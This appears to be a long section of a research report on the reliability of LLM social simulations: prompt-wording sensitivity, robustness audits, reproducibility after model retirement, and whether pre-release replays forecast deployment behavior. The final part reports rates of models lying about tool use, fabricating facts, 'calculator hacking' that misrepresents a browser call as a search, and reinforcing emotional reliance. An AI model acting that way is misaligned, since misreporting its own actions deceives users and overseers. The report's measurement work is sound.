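| Model | Shift against fixed strategies | Shift against each other | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 |
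| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 |

Interaction between two copies of a model doesn't always amplify the effect of changing the persona's format. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from prose to a table, the shift was 0.589 against fixed strategies but only 0.012 between two copies, an amplification of about −0.58. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against fixed strategies would have concluded that the table had the larger effect, but between two copies the list did.

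Reciprocity could plausibly explain the amplification, since one defection can provoke another and the two copies can get stuck defecting. But the prompts also differed. Models playing a fixed strategy were told that the opponent followed an unknown external policy, while models playing a copy were told that the opponent was another model with the same prompt framing. A model might cooperate more readily with a player it expects to think the same way, even before either has moved. The choice of fixed strategies also matters, because the average shift will be small if some of them lead a model to make the same moves whatever its persona. The measure shows that sensitivity differs between the settings, but not that interaction causes the whole difference.

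### The echo-chamber simulation

In the second simulation, which had no payoffs, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. Each had a fixed opinion on a five-point scale and saw recent posts from its neighbors. An active agent could post, repost, reply or stay silent.

Ye and colleagues measured *stance assortativity*, the tendency of agents to interact within their own opinion group more than expected by chance. If 55% of interactions are within groups and 40% would be expected by chance, the assortativity is (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. They also reported the unadjusted share of interactions within groups.

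They then rewrote each agent's profile from bullet points to prose:

| Effect of prose instead of bullets | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with the same type of action | 99.7% | 93.6% | 85.0% | 66.3% |
| Decisions with the same target | 55.1% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 14.4% |
| Interaction with other groups (points) | +5.15 | −0.93 | +2.31 | −7.35 |
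| Stance assortativity | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |
| Share within groups | −0.051 | +0.010 | −0.023 | +0.072 |

GPT-5.2's agents almost always took the same type of action in both versions, but they often chose a different agent to reply to or repost. The changes in assortativity for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were not statistically significant.

The figures for matching targets need a baseline because two runs with identical profiles would also diverge. The models' choices are partly random, and one different post changes what the neighbors see. The measure also counts a pair of decisions as a mismatch if neither has a target, as when an agent writes a new post in both versions. We therefore can't infer from the 55.1% how many choices the rewriting changed. The difference in assortativity is better evidence because it compares averages over 30 runs.

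Changes to the simulated world had more consistent effects. Raising the chance that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity by 0.068 to 0.108 across all four models. Doubling the agents' memory from two rounds to four increased it by 0.063 to 0.092 for every model except GPT-5.2, where it had no clear effect. Showing agents ten posts instead of five changed it by at most 0.015. Rewriting the profiles changed assortativity nearly three times as much as raising the activity rate did for GPT-5.2, but less than the activity rate did for the other three models.

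In May, the same team had reported nearly the opposite for GPT-5.2. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that activity had no significant effect, but that making more posts visible raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. The October estimate for visible posts is 0.001, and its confidence interval, −0.018 to 0.021, excludes the earlier increase of 0.030. Both papers describe 30 runs per condition and the same default settings, and neither explains the difference. The smaller effects in this simulation are therefore less certain than their confidence intervals suggest.

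### Seven settings at once

Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) instead chose the values of seven settings at random for each of 595 runs of a simulated social network. The settings included the model, the number of agents and the shape of the network, with 1,024 possible combinations.

The choice of model mattered most for how opinions changed, though it explained only 9% of the variation in whether agents moved toward consensus. A biased news agent had no measurable effect, even in the network's best-connected position.

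The effects of some settings depended on other settings. When agents based on Qwen could see their own earlier survey answers, their average loss of consensus shrank from 0.107 to 0.004. For agents based on Minitaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, the average loss was 0.095 either way. Seeing the answers also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in populations of 1,024 or more. A researcher who tested this setting with 64 agents and one model could easily have concluded that it didn't matter.

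### Does the game exaggerate the problem?

The largest effect, about 75 percentage points, came from a game with two choices and fixed payoffs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both sustain themselves in that game, so a small change may decide which one the players settle into. A social network with 100 agents and several possible actions may have no such tipping point. In the network, the profile format changed GPT-5.2's interactions with other groups by only about 5 percentage points.

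But the effect on the network's structure may have been large. Assortativity was 0.247 with the default settings in May, so if the October baseline was similar, a drop of 0.194 removed most of the echo chamber.

The network's agents had fixed opinions and a subject to discuss, and the game's players had a goal, so neither simulation resembles two models talking freely. The February self-play experiment compared only five similar openings, so it is still unclear how much formatting alone affects free conversation.

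### When do two wordings mean the same thing?

A researcher can make a simulation look fragile by treating two different prompts as equivalent. The network profiles are a mild example, because the bullet version gives an agent's opinion as a number with a scale, while the prose version gives it only in words.

A model may respond differently to a prompt and a faithful paraphrase of it. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out that text conveys much more to a language model than its literal meaning. A bulleted profile may resemble a game manual in the training data, while the same profile written as a paragraph may resemble a story. That would explain why the responses change, but the change would still be unacceptable in a simulation of people unless people also reacted that way.

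Stability alone is a poor goal, since an agent that always makes the same choice is perfectly stable. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes *selective robustness* instead. Behavior should stay the same when only the wording changes but respond when the simulated world changes in a relevant way.

In one test, a hospital manager decided whether to send emergency supplies to another hospital. In one world, a regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital had its own. The researchers expected more transfers in the regional world. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with five amounts or types of background information and four wordings, making ten calls for each combination of world, model, background and wording, or 800 in total.

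When the prompt required the manager to follow the relevant procedure, Sol came close to the ideal. Its probability of a transfer was 92.0 points higher in the regional world than in the local one, and the wording changed it by only 3.9 points on average. Terra's probability was 77.1 points higher in the regional world, but one wording had a large effect in the local world. A paraphrase that mostly reordered the sentences gave a transfer probability of 89.9% there, while the other three wordings gave at most 0.9%.

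Terra's average sensitivity to wording was only 15.0 points, which hides its failure on one paraphrase. Greiche and colleagues compared three wordings with a standard one. In the local world, the paraphrase differed from the standard by 89 points and the other two wordings by less than a point each, for an average of about 30. The regional world had almost no differences, so averaging the two worlds halved the figure. If the paraphrase had been the standard, the local average would have been about 89. An audit should therefore report the result for the worst wording as well as the average.

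Greiche and colleagues checked the wordings themselves, without independent raters. Sol had also helped draft the wordings, which might have given it an advantage. A better procedure would have people who don't know the hypothesis judge whether the versions mean the same thing. For a simulation of human behavior, researchers could also give both versions to people and see whether their decisions differ.

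### When a sensitive result is still informative

A simulation with GPT-5.2 can't settle whether strategic people cooperate, because its answer changes from "almost always" to "seldom" when a paragraph in the prompt is rewritten as a list. But if the question is how GPT-5.2 itself behaves, that change is a finding, and it would be useful to a developer whose agents receive their instructions as lists.

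Most of the studies in this report are about the models themselves, so their results still have value when they are sensitive to wording, but researchers have to state them more narrowly. For example, a result could support the claim that "GPT-5.2 cooperates with this persona in prose", but it would be wrong to conclude from it that "GPT-5.2 is cooperative".

A simulated result's sensitivity to a real feature of the world can be informative. In the May paper, Ye and colleagues varied how strongly the initial network connected agents with similar opinions. The share of interactions within groups was 46.2% in the least clustered network and about 54% in the other two. Using 50% as the dividing line, they concluded that the echo chamber depends on the network. But agents in the least clustered network also favored their own group more than chance would predict (assortativity was 0.142), so whether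 it had an echo chamber depends on the measure used.

### Claims no stronger than their audits

Ye and colleagues argue in the same paper that the claims drawn from a simulation should be no stronger than its robustness audits support. They distinguish three levels of claim. An exploratory claim, which suggests a possibility worth studying, needs only modest checks that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as what causes polarization, needs broader checks, and a claim meant to guide policy needs the most extensive ones.

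Their audit scheme, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), lists what a researcher could vary. It sorts changes to the simulated world into three levels and lists changes of presentation separately:

| Part of the scheme | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Micro: the agent | Model, persona, beliefs and reasoning, memory |
| Meso: the interaction | Rules for who acts and when, interventions such as moderation |
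| Macro: the system | Network and environment, size and makeup of the population |
| Presentation | Format, order of instructions, wording, form of the history, order of interactions |

An accompanying "audit card" has five steps. The researcher states the claim, decides which changes ought to matter, fixes the tests and the passing criterion in advance, reports the effects, and then limits the claim accordingly. The possible verdicts are robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, and inconclusive.

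The second step requires a lot of judgment. Ye and colleagues classify the activity rate as irrelevant to whether an echo chamber forms, but how often people post is a feature of real social networks. Someone who classified it as relevant would treat the same sensitivity as a limit on the claim's scope, not as a flaw in the simulation. The passing criterion matters just as much. The May paper called the echo-chamber result limited in scope, while the October paper called it inconclusive because there was no specified criterion for whether an echo chamber was present.

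A full audit would take a lot of computation. One run of the network simulation takes about 450 model calls, since 30 of the 100 agents are active in an average round. Testing the original set-up and one alternative for each of the 13 TRAILS dimensions, with 30 runs apiece, would take 189,000 calls per model. Testing every combination would take about 110 million. The random sampling of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues needs much less computation because every run provides information about all the settings, but each of their runs still took 2 to 11 hours on a graphics processor.

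TRAILS advises researchers to start with the settings most likely to affect the claim, try several alternatives for each, include more than one model family before generalizing, and report what they left untested.

### The case for exploring first

Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. A mistaken idea does little harm if a study with people will test it anyway. They also cite research in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects of 70 survey experiments, after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. This is good evidence that models can anticipate people's responses, but the experiments didn't involve agents influencing each other, so they didn't test for amplification.

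The two positions are compatible in principle, because Ye and colleagues ask for only modest evidence from exploratory work, but exploratory results are often used to support stronger claims. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for presenting a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism while doing little to measure how much runs vary. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), which reviews 21 studies, recommends matching the depth of validation to the research question.

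Exploratory work doesn't need a full audit, but the checks that need the fewest model calls are still worth running. A two-player game of ten rounds takes 20 calls, so comparing two formats with 30 runs each takes 1,200. That comparison would have revealed the problem with GPT-5.2. A researcher could then decide whether the idea was still worth testing with people.

### A minimal audit for one finding

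Consider Anthropic's finding that consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose the claim to test is that this happens in most conversations when the copies are free to discuss anything. A small audit could have four conditions:

| Opening | Expected result | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The original invitation | Consciousness dominates in more than half | 50 |
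| A paraphrase that independent readers judge equivalent | The same | 50 |
| The original content as a bullet list | The same | 50 |
| The original plus a request to discuss climbing | A clearly lower share | 50 |

The last condition tests whether the measure responds to a real change. The audit needs 200 runs, or 6,000 turns if each run has 30. A second judge could label the same transcripts without new runs.

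The researcher should set the criterion for passing in advance. With 50 runs per opening, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above one half if consciousness dominates in at least 32. If the true share is 72%, each opening will pass about 92% of the time, and all three free openings will pass about 78% of the time. With 30 runs each, all three would pass less than a third of the time, so the audit would often fail to support a true claim.

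If one of the free openings produced 18 or fewer such conversations, the claim would be sensitive to implementation. A count from 19 to 31 would be inconclusive. Counts of 32 or more would support the word "most" for this model and these openings, but they wouldn't show that wording has no effect, since one opening could produce 65% and another 95%. Estimating the difference between two openings to within 10 percentage points would take about 155 runs of each. Extending the claim to four models would take 800 runs instead of 200.

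## Can the results be reproduced?

Outsiders can no longer run such an audit of Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platforms, because the company retired it on June 15, 2026, along with Claude Opus 4, the model from the original bliss observation. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to retired models fail, but some cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates.

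Whether anyone can still reproduce the 72% figure depends on which of three checks they have in mind:

| Check | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Program, prompts, model and settings | Something changed that nobody controlled |
| Repeat the study with new runs | The set-up, but not the random choices | The original result was partly chance |
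| Rebuild the study from its description | Only what the researchers wrote down | The description left out something important |

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses "reproducibility" only for rerunning the original experiments. But even a perfect rerun would be little evidence of how often models discuss consciousness. Someone who gets the same transcript ten times has confirmed that the program works, but still has only one observation of the model. Getting the same result with a newly written program is better evidence, because the new program is unlikely to contain the same mistakes as the old one.

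### Why a fixed seed is not enough

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program uses a random number to choose one. A fixed seed makes the program repeat the same random numbers, but the probabilities can still change between runs. Suppose the random number is 0.6000, and the program chooses "yes" if that number is below the probability of "yes". The program chooses "yes" if the probability is 0.6001, but another token if it is 0.5999.

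The probabilities change because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order varies. A provider processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore get a different answer when more people are using the service. This can happen even at temperature 0, when the model always picks the most probable token, because two tokens may be almost tied. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks and found that the token probabilities fluctuated.

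Long conversations are especially hard to reproduce. Suppose rounding changes one token in 1,000. A 50-token answer will come out the same about 95% of the time, but a conversation of 30 messages with 200 tokens each will come out the same only about 0.2% of the time, because it has 6,000 tokens. After the first change, each later message responds to a different history. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise concludes that models with shorter answers are less affected, because fewer tokens can vary.

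OpenAI's *Advanced usage* advises developers who want repeatable output to keep the seed and every other setting the same. OpenAI also provides a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when it has changed the model's configuration. Microsoft warns that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Providers can also remove settings. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's interface rejects any request that specifies a temperature, so researchers using it can't repeat a study at the temperature originally reported.

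Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware have more control. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built on these routines in SGLang, a program for running models. The hardware still has to match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change a model's responses.

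### When the model is gone

Several other models in the studies described so far have retired or soon will. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' conversations and also judged them, retired on November 30, 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, whose copies ended up exchanging blank messages in the February experiment, will retire on January 22, 2027.

The problem extends well beyond self-play. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, developers had deprecated at least one model version used in 71.6% of those 20,575 papers, meaning it was due for retirement or already retired. About a third of the papers had used a version that was no longer available, and 1,348 had used only closed models that were no longer available. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an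 exact version. In biomedical research, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found a median of 538 days between a paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used.

Anthropic could presumably still repeat the bliss experiment itself, because it has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that define a model. It also hopes to make past models available again, and it has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paid subscribers since that model's formal retirement.

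A claim about an older model can't be checked by testing a newer one. Anthropic recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Claude Sonnet 4, but if copies of Sonnet 5.5 rarely discussed consciousness, that wouldn't be evidence against the 72% figure for Sonnet 4. It would be a new finding about a different model, like the figure of under 5% for Opus 4.6.

Reproducing a study requires complete materials as well as access to the model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run. Two of these seemed partly reproducible, and the other three did not.

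### How many observations are in a run?

Anyone who repeats a study also has to decide what to count as a sample. Three runs with eight agents each involve 24 agents, but agents that have talked to each other are not independent samples, because one persuasive agent can change how the other seven behave.

Let *r* be the correlation between agents in the same run. It is 0 if they are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if they are all identical. If one agent's score has variance *s*², the average of *m* agents in a run has this variance:

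**variance of the average = (*s*² ÷ *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)**

The first part is the variance for independent agents. The second is the penalty for correlation, because each agent shares some of its variation with the *m* − 1 others. Dividing the total number of agents, *n*, by this penalty gives the *effective sample size*:

**effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)**

With 24 agents, eight per run and a correlation of 0.5, this is 24 ÷ 4.5, or about 5. A confidence interval that treats all 24 as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be. Adding agents to the same runs hardly helps:

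| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | Agents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs of 8 agents | 24 | 5.3 |
| 3 runs of 100 agents | 300 | 5.9 |
| 6 runs of 8 agents | 48 | 10.7 |

In Emergence World, for example, the ten deaths in the Grok population are probably closer to one observation than to ten, because the agents shared an economy and took part in the same fights.

### Does conversation change identical copies?

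Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of a model remain interchangeable after they interact. Their test, SocCogEval, used eight copies of a Qwen model that had to divide a budget among five purposes. Half received a private brief that favored one set of priorities, and the other half received a different brief. The copies then talked in pairs within their own half for 30 rounds.

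Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire that had nothing to do with the budget. Zheng and colleagues added up how far its scores on five traits had moved, ignoring the direction. They compared these copies with others that received the same briefs but didn't interact. In a further condition, each copy wrote privately about the budget for 30 rounds, with the same number of model calls as in the conversations. The researchers did all this with two budgets, one for community grants and one for a company introducing AI:

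| Average drift | Community grants | Company budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Brief and private writing | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

For the community grants, conversation increased drift by 0.917 over the brief alone, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. All eight runs with conversation drifted more than any of the five without it. Only one of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five produces this complete separation, so the p-value is about 0.0008. The effect remained when the copies answered the questionnaire at temperature 0, so random variation in their answers doesn't explain it.

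But private writing alone increased drift by 0.688, three-quarters as much as conversation did. The remaining difference of 0.230 was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), and neither was the difference of 0.200 for the company budget (p = 0.392). The study is therefore good evidence that a long history of text changes a model's answers, but only weak evidence that the history has to include anyone else. Kong and colleagues' results for an agent that read only its own output are grounds for a similar doubt about semantic collapse.

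The experiment was too small to rule out a separate effect of conversation. Given how much the runs varied, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.230 in the community-grant scenario would require roughly 18 runs per condition. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.200 in the company scenario would require about 50.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. With the community grants, copies that had neither a brief nor a conversation drifted 0.425 more than copies with only a brief. The copies that talked drifted only 0.492 more than the group with neither. That group had just three runs, so the 0.492 figure is less certain, but the comparison shows that "no interaction" can describe different conditions, such as having a brief or not.

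The correlations within runs ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, which gives little support to the title's claim about independence. In both scenarios, the correlation was lower among copies that had talked than among copies that hadn't. The largest reduction in effective sample size, from 40 agents to 21, was in a condition without any interaction. These estimates come from only five to eight runs per condition and cover only how much the copies drifted. Copies could influence each other in ways the estimates don't capture, and wording did become more similar within the groups that talked.

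Zheng and colleagues are still right to treat the run as the unit of analysis, because a researcher usually doesn't know the correlation in advance, and it may be much higher for another outcome. In 53 of Fadel and colleagues' group runs, for instance, every agent that still held a stance ended up on the same side.

### One published run per world

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each Emergence World configuration several times, and that the numbers varied while each world kept the same overall character. But they published only one run of each configuration.

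Agreement between a few runs is limited evidence. Suppose "several" means three, and all three Grok worlds collapsed. That would happen about 5% of the time even if the true chance of collapse were only 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With ten worlds, the true chance would have to be about 74% for all of them to collapse that often.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) could not obtain the simulation's engine, so they rebuilt the world from its published materials. They used a newer Grok because the original had been retired. The number of crimes in their baseline worlds ranged from 0 to 33 across three seeds. In a later baseline, one agent, Anchor, whose profile calls for physical confrontation, committed 152 of the 191 crimes.

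These numbers can't confirm or refute the original ones because the model and many of the rules were different. But they show that a crime total from one run may be a poor predictor of the next, and they suggest that one agent can account for most of a ten-agent total. Anchor's profile isn't the only factor, though, since it committed only three offenses in Emergence World's mixed population, where it ran on Gemini.

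Emergence World is even harder to rerun exactly because its agents receive real New York weather and current news and can search the internet. All five worlds had the same weather and news schedules, which makes them comparable, but a new run next year would receive different news. The operators can turn these live connections off, and a researcher who wants to repeat a run should either do that or save everything the agents received.

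### What a report has to contain

A rebuilt study can fail because of a single sentence in the prompt. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) demonstrated this with a published simulation in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two names and earn points when their choices match. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. Someone rebuilding the game could easily miss this and tell the model that it is the player.

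Downes and colleagues ran each version 20 times. Runs settled on the name "M" 35% of the time with the observer prompt and every time with the player prompt, where they also settled about three times as fast. Five other changes, such as listing the oldest memories first, made no detectable difference, although 20 runs are only enough to detect large effects. The team used a different model and temperature from the original study, so the result applies to their version of the game.

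They propose a reporting standard that extends ODD, an established format for describing simulations of interacting agents. It adds five blocks, which would also suit a self-play study:

| Block | What it records | Example from self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | What an agent remembers, can do and can see of others | Each copy keeps the full conversation and sees its partner as the user |
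| Identity | The persona and its exact wording | "You are a helpful assistant" |
| Inference configuration | Version, provider, access dates and settings for every model | The dated versions of the speakers, the judge and the encoder |
| Behavioral submodel | How the program builds prompts and interprets replies | The opening message, the length limit, and what happens after a blank reply |
| Validation | Number of runs, variation, controls and sensitivity to wording | 200 runs, plus a second set with a paraphrased opening |

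The third block would have required Ko and Geiping to name their encoder, which they describe only by its type and number of dimensions. The fourth block is for reporting how often the program failed to read a reply. The Prisoner's Dilemma study didn't report this number, and it counted unreadable answers as defections. In Downes and colleagues' own runs, the program failed to read the reply in 127 of about 32,000 calls.

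Exact model versions also matter within a study. Zheng and colleagues used the model name "deepseek-chat" for DeepSeek runs with conversation and "deepseek-v4-flash" for runs without it. Because they didn't record the exact versions, a difference between the conditions could come from the model rather than the conversation.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations. For 77% of the items about building prompts and interpreting replies, a reader would have to guess at least part of the answer. No paper fully specified its main model call, and none recorded a system fingerprint. Providers are partly responsible for the missing fingerprints. Downes and colleagues couldn't record one either, because Amazon Bedrock doesn't supply it.

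One person scored all 28 papers, so the 77% is a rough estimate. Nobody has yet tested whether the standard helps people rebuild a study, or how much work it takes to fill in. Still, researchers have already made all these choices by the time they run a simulation, and writing them down takes little work compared with running it again.

Dong and colleagues' checklist adds a plan for when a model is retired. Researchers studying self-play in a closed model could, for example, repeat the experiment with an open model and archive its weights. Others could then check the procedure, though they still couldn't reproduce the finding about the closed model.

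### What transcripts allow others to check

Complete transcripts let people check an analysis even when they can't run the model. They can recount words, use another encoder, or have people label the conversations without seeing the original labels. In the February self-play experiment, a reader of the transcripts noticed the marker that cast doubt on the supposed human facilitator. Akkil and colleagues released the logs of their representative runs, so someone should be able to find out why one source gives 352 crimes for the mixed world and the other 237.

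Smaller releases can be useful too. Zheng and colleagues published the average drift of every run, so anyone can recalculate the 0.917. They also released the questionnaire answers, which let others try a different measure of drift.

To support such checks, a release should include every run, with failed and interrupted ones marked, because a few selected transcripts can't show how common a behavior is. It should also include everything the model received, such as system instructions and retrieved memories. Otherwise, a reader might mistake a response to an instruction for spontaneous behavior.

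Full transcripts let readers check how much a result depends on its definitions. With those from May 2025, for example, a reader could apply Anthropic's later definition of a dominant topic to the original Claude Opus 4 conversations and see how much of the gap between 90% and about 35% remains. Transcripts can't show what a model would have done with another prompt, or whether new runs would end the same way.

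## Do these measures predict what happens in deployment?

A result can be reproducible without predicting what happens in deployment. If someone repeated Anthropic's self-play experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 and got 72% again, a developer still wouldn't know whether users ever have such conversations or whether the tendency is associated with anything harmful.

To show that a measure predicts behavior in deployment, researchers have to choose it before they know the outcome. Otherwise they can try many measures and keep one that fits by chance. If they test 20 independent measures with no predictive value, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is about 64%. They also have to take the outcome from real use and show that the forecast beats a simple baseline, such as assuming that a new model will behave like the previous one.

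A measure that gets the rate wrong can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. Self-play greatly overstated how often Claude Opus 4's conversations with users turn to consciousness, but it might still indicate which of two models discusses consciousness more often with users. None of the self-play studies described so far tested this.

### Forecasts inside a simulation

The easiest forecast to check is about the later part of the same run. Kong and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each three-agent conversation and used it to predict the value at which the conversation's distance from its start would level off. Each curve had only four informative points, because 50 rounds make five intervals and the first interval's distance from itself is always zero.

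The forecasts missed by 0.060 on average, nearly a third of the average late distance of 0.192. Guessing that average every time might have done better. The late distances have a standard deviation of 0.056, so if they are roughly normally distributed, this guess would miss by about 0.045 on average. Someone forecasting a new run wouldn't know its late distance, but guessing the average of the other 14 runs would raise the error only to about 0.048.

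This comparison assumes that the forecasts cover the same 15 runs as the average. Kong and colleagues treat the curve as a rule of thumb and claim only that the early rounds contain some information about the plateau. Even a perfect forecast would predict what happens in the simulation, not in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of misbehavior by OpenAI's models with their behavior in real use. The researchers took conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its replies to real users.

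Eleven of the categories cover forbidden content, and the other nine cover misalignment. The researchers refined the misalignment categories from a list in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4.

Most of the users wanted something, so these aren't open-ended interactions in the strict sense. But the researchers sampled ordinary conversations and labeled what the model did, without scoring a task. That makes the study a close relative of the labeling studies, with the important addition of a later outcome. A selection of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

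| Behavior | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
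| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, but only about three times the previous model's rate.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

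The researchers had preregistered a stricter test. The replay was more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so there is no good evidence that it was the better forecast overall.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better where behavior changed most. It beat a baseline that predicts no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and the baseline is bound to do badly where the change is large. A developer can reasonably use the replay as a warning of large shifts if they expect some false warnings.

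The replay looks better when compared with a more traditional test, which uses prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Across nine categories and three releases, the replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. Among the 13 larger changes, the replay was correct for 12 and the prompts for seven. The replay also estimated the size of GPT-5.4's rates more accurately in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

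The forecasts in the table were also made after GPT-5.4's release. The team had registered a first set before the release, then improved the method and registered the set in the table before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. This protects against fitting the forecasts to the outcomes, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set.

### Why the replay missed

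To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations in the test environment. If that environment had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the replays would have reproduced the real rates, but they didn't in the categories with the largest errors. The researchers concluded that most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and ChatGPT, and that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the difference they suspect was mainly responsible.

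The rates also change after release, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to OpenAI's instructions for the model may explain some of this variation. A single "deployment rate" is therefore an average over a period, and a forecast that is right for one week can be wrong for another.

Replaying one reply also can't show drift that develops over many turns, unless the drift had already begun in the older model's conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates for these 20 categories. Simulating more turns may matter more for something like the bliss state, which took dozens of turns to develop. Emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions are probably the categories closest to that kind of drift. The forecasts for both were too low, and the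 old rates were slightly closer.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So outsiders can make a rough forecast, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

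### Behavior too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 simulated conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of missing it. If users have a million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. The developer would need about 30,000 simulated conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

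The same arithmetic applies to self-play. If a behavior never appears in 200 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls such an absence an "empty-tail artifact". In its experiment, the failure rate was one in 1,000, and none of the 30 groups of 50 trials contained a failure. This is close to the formula's prediction of 28.5 groups without one.

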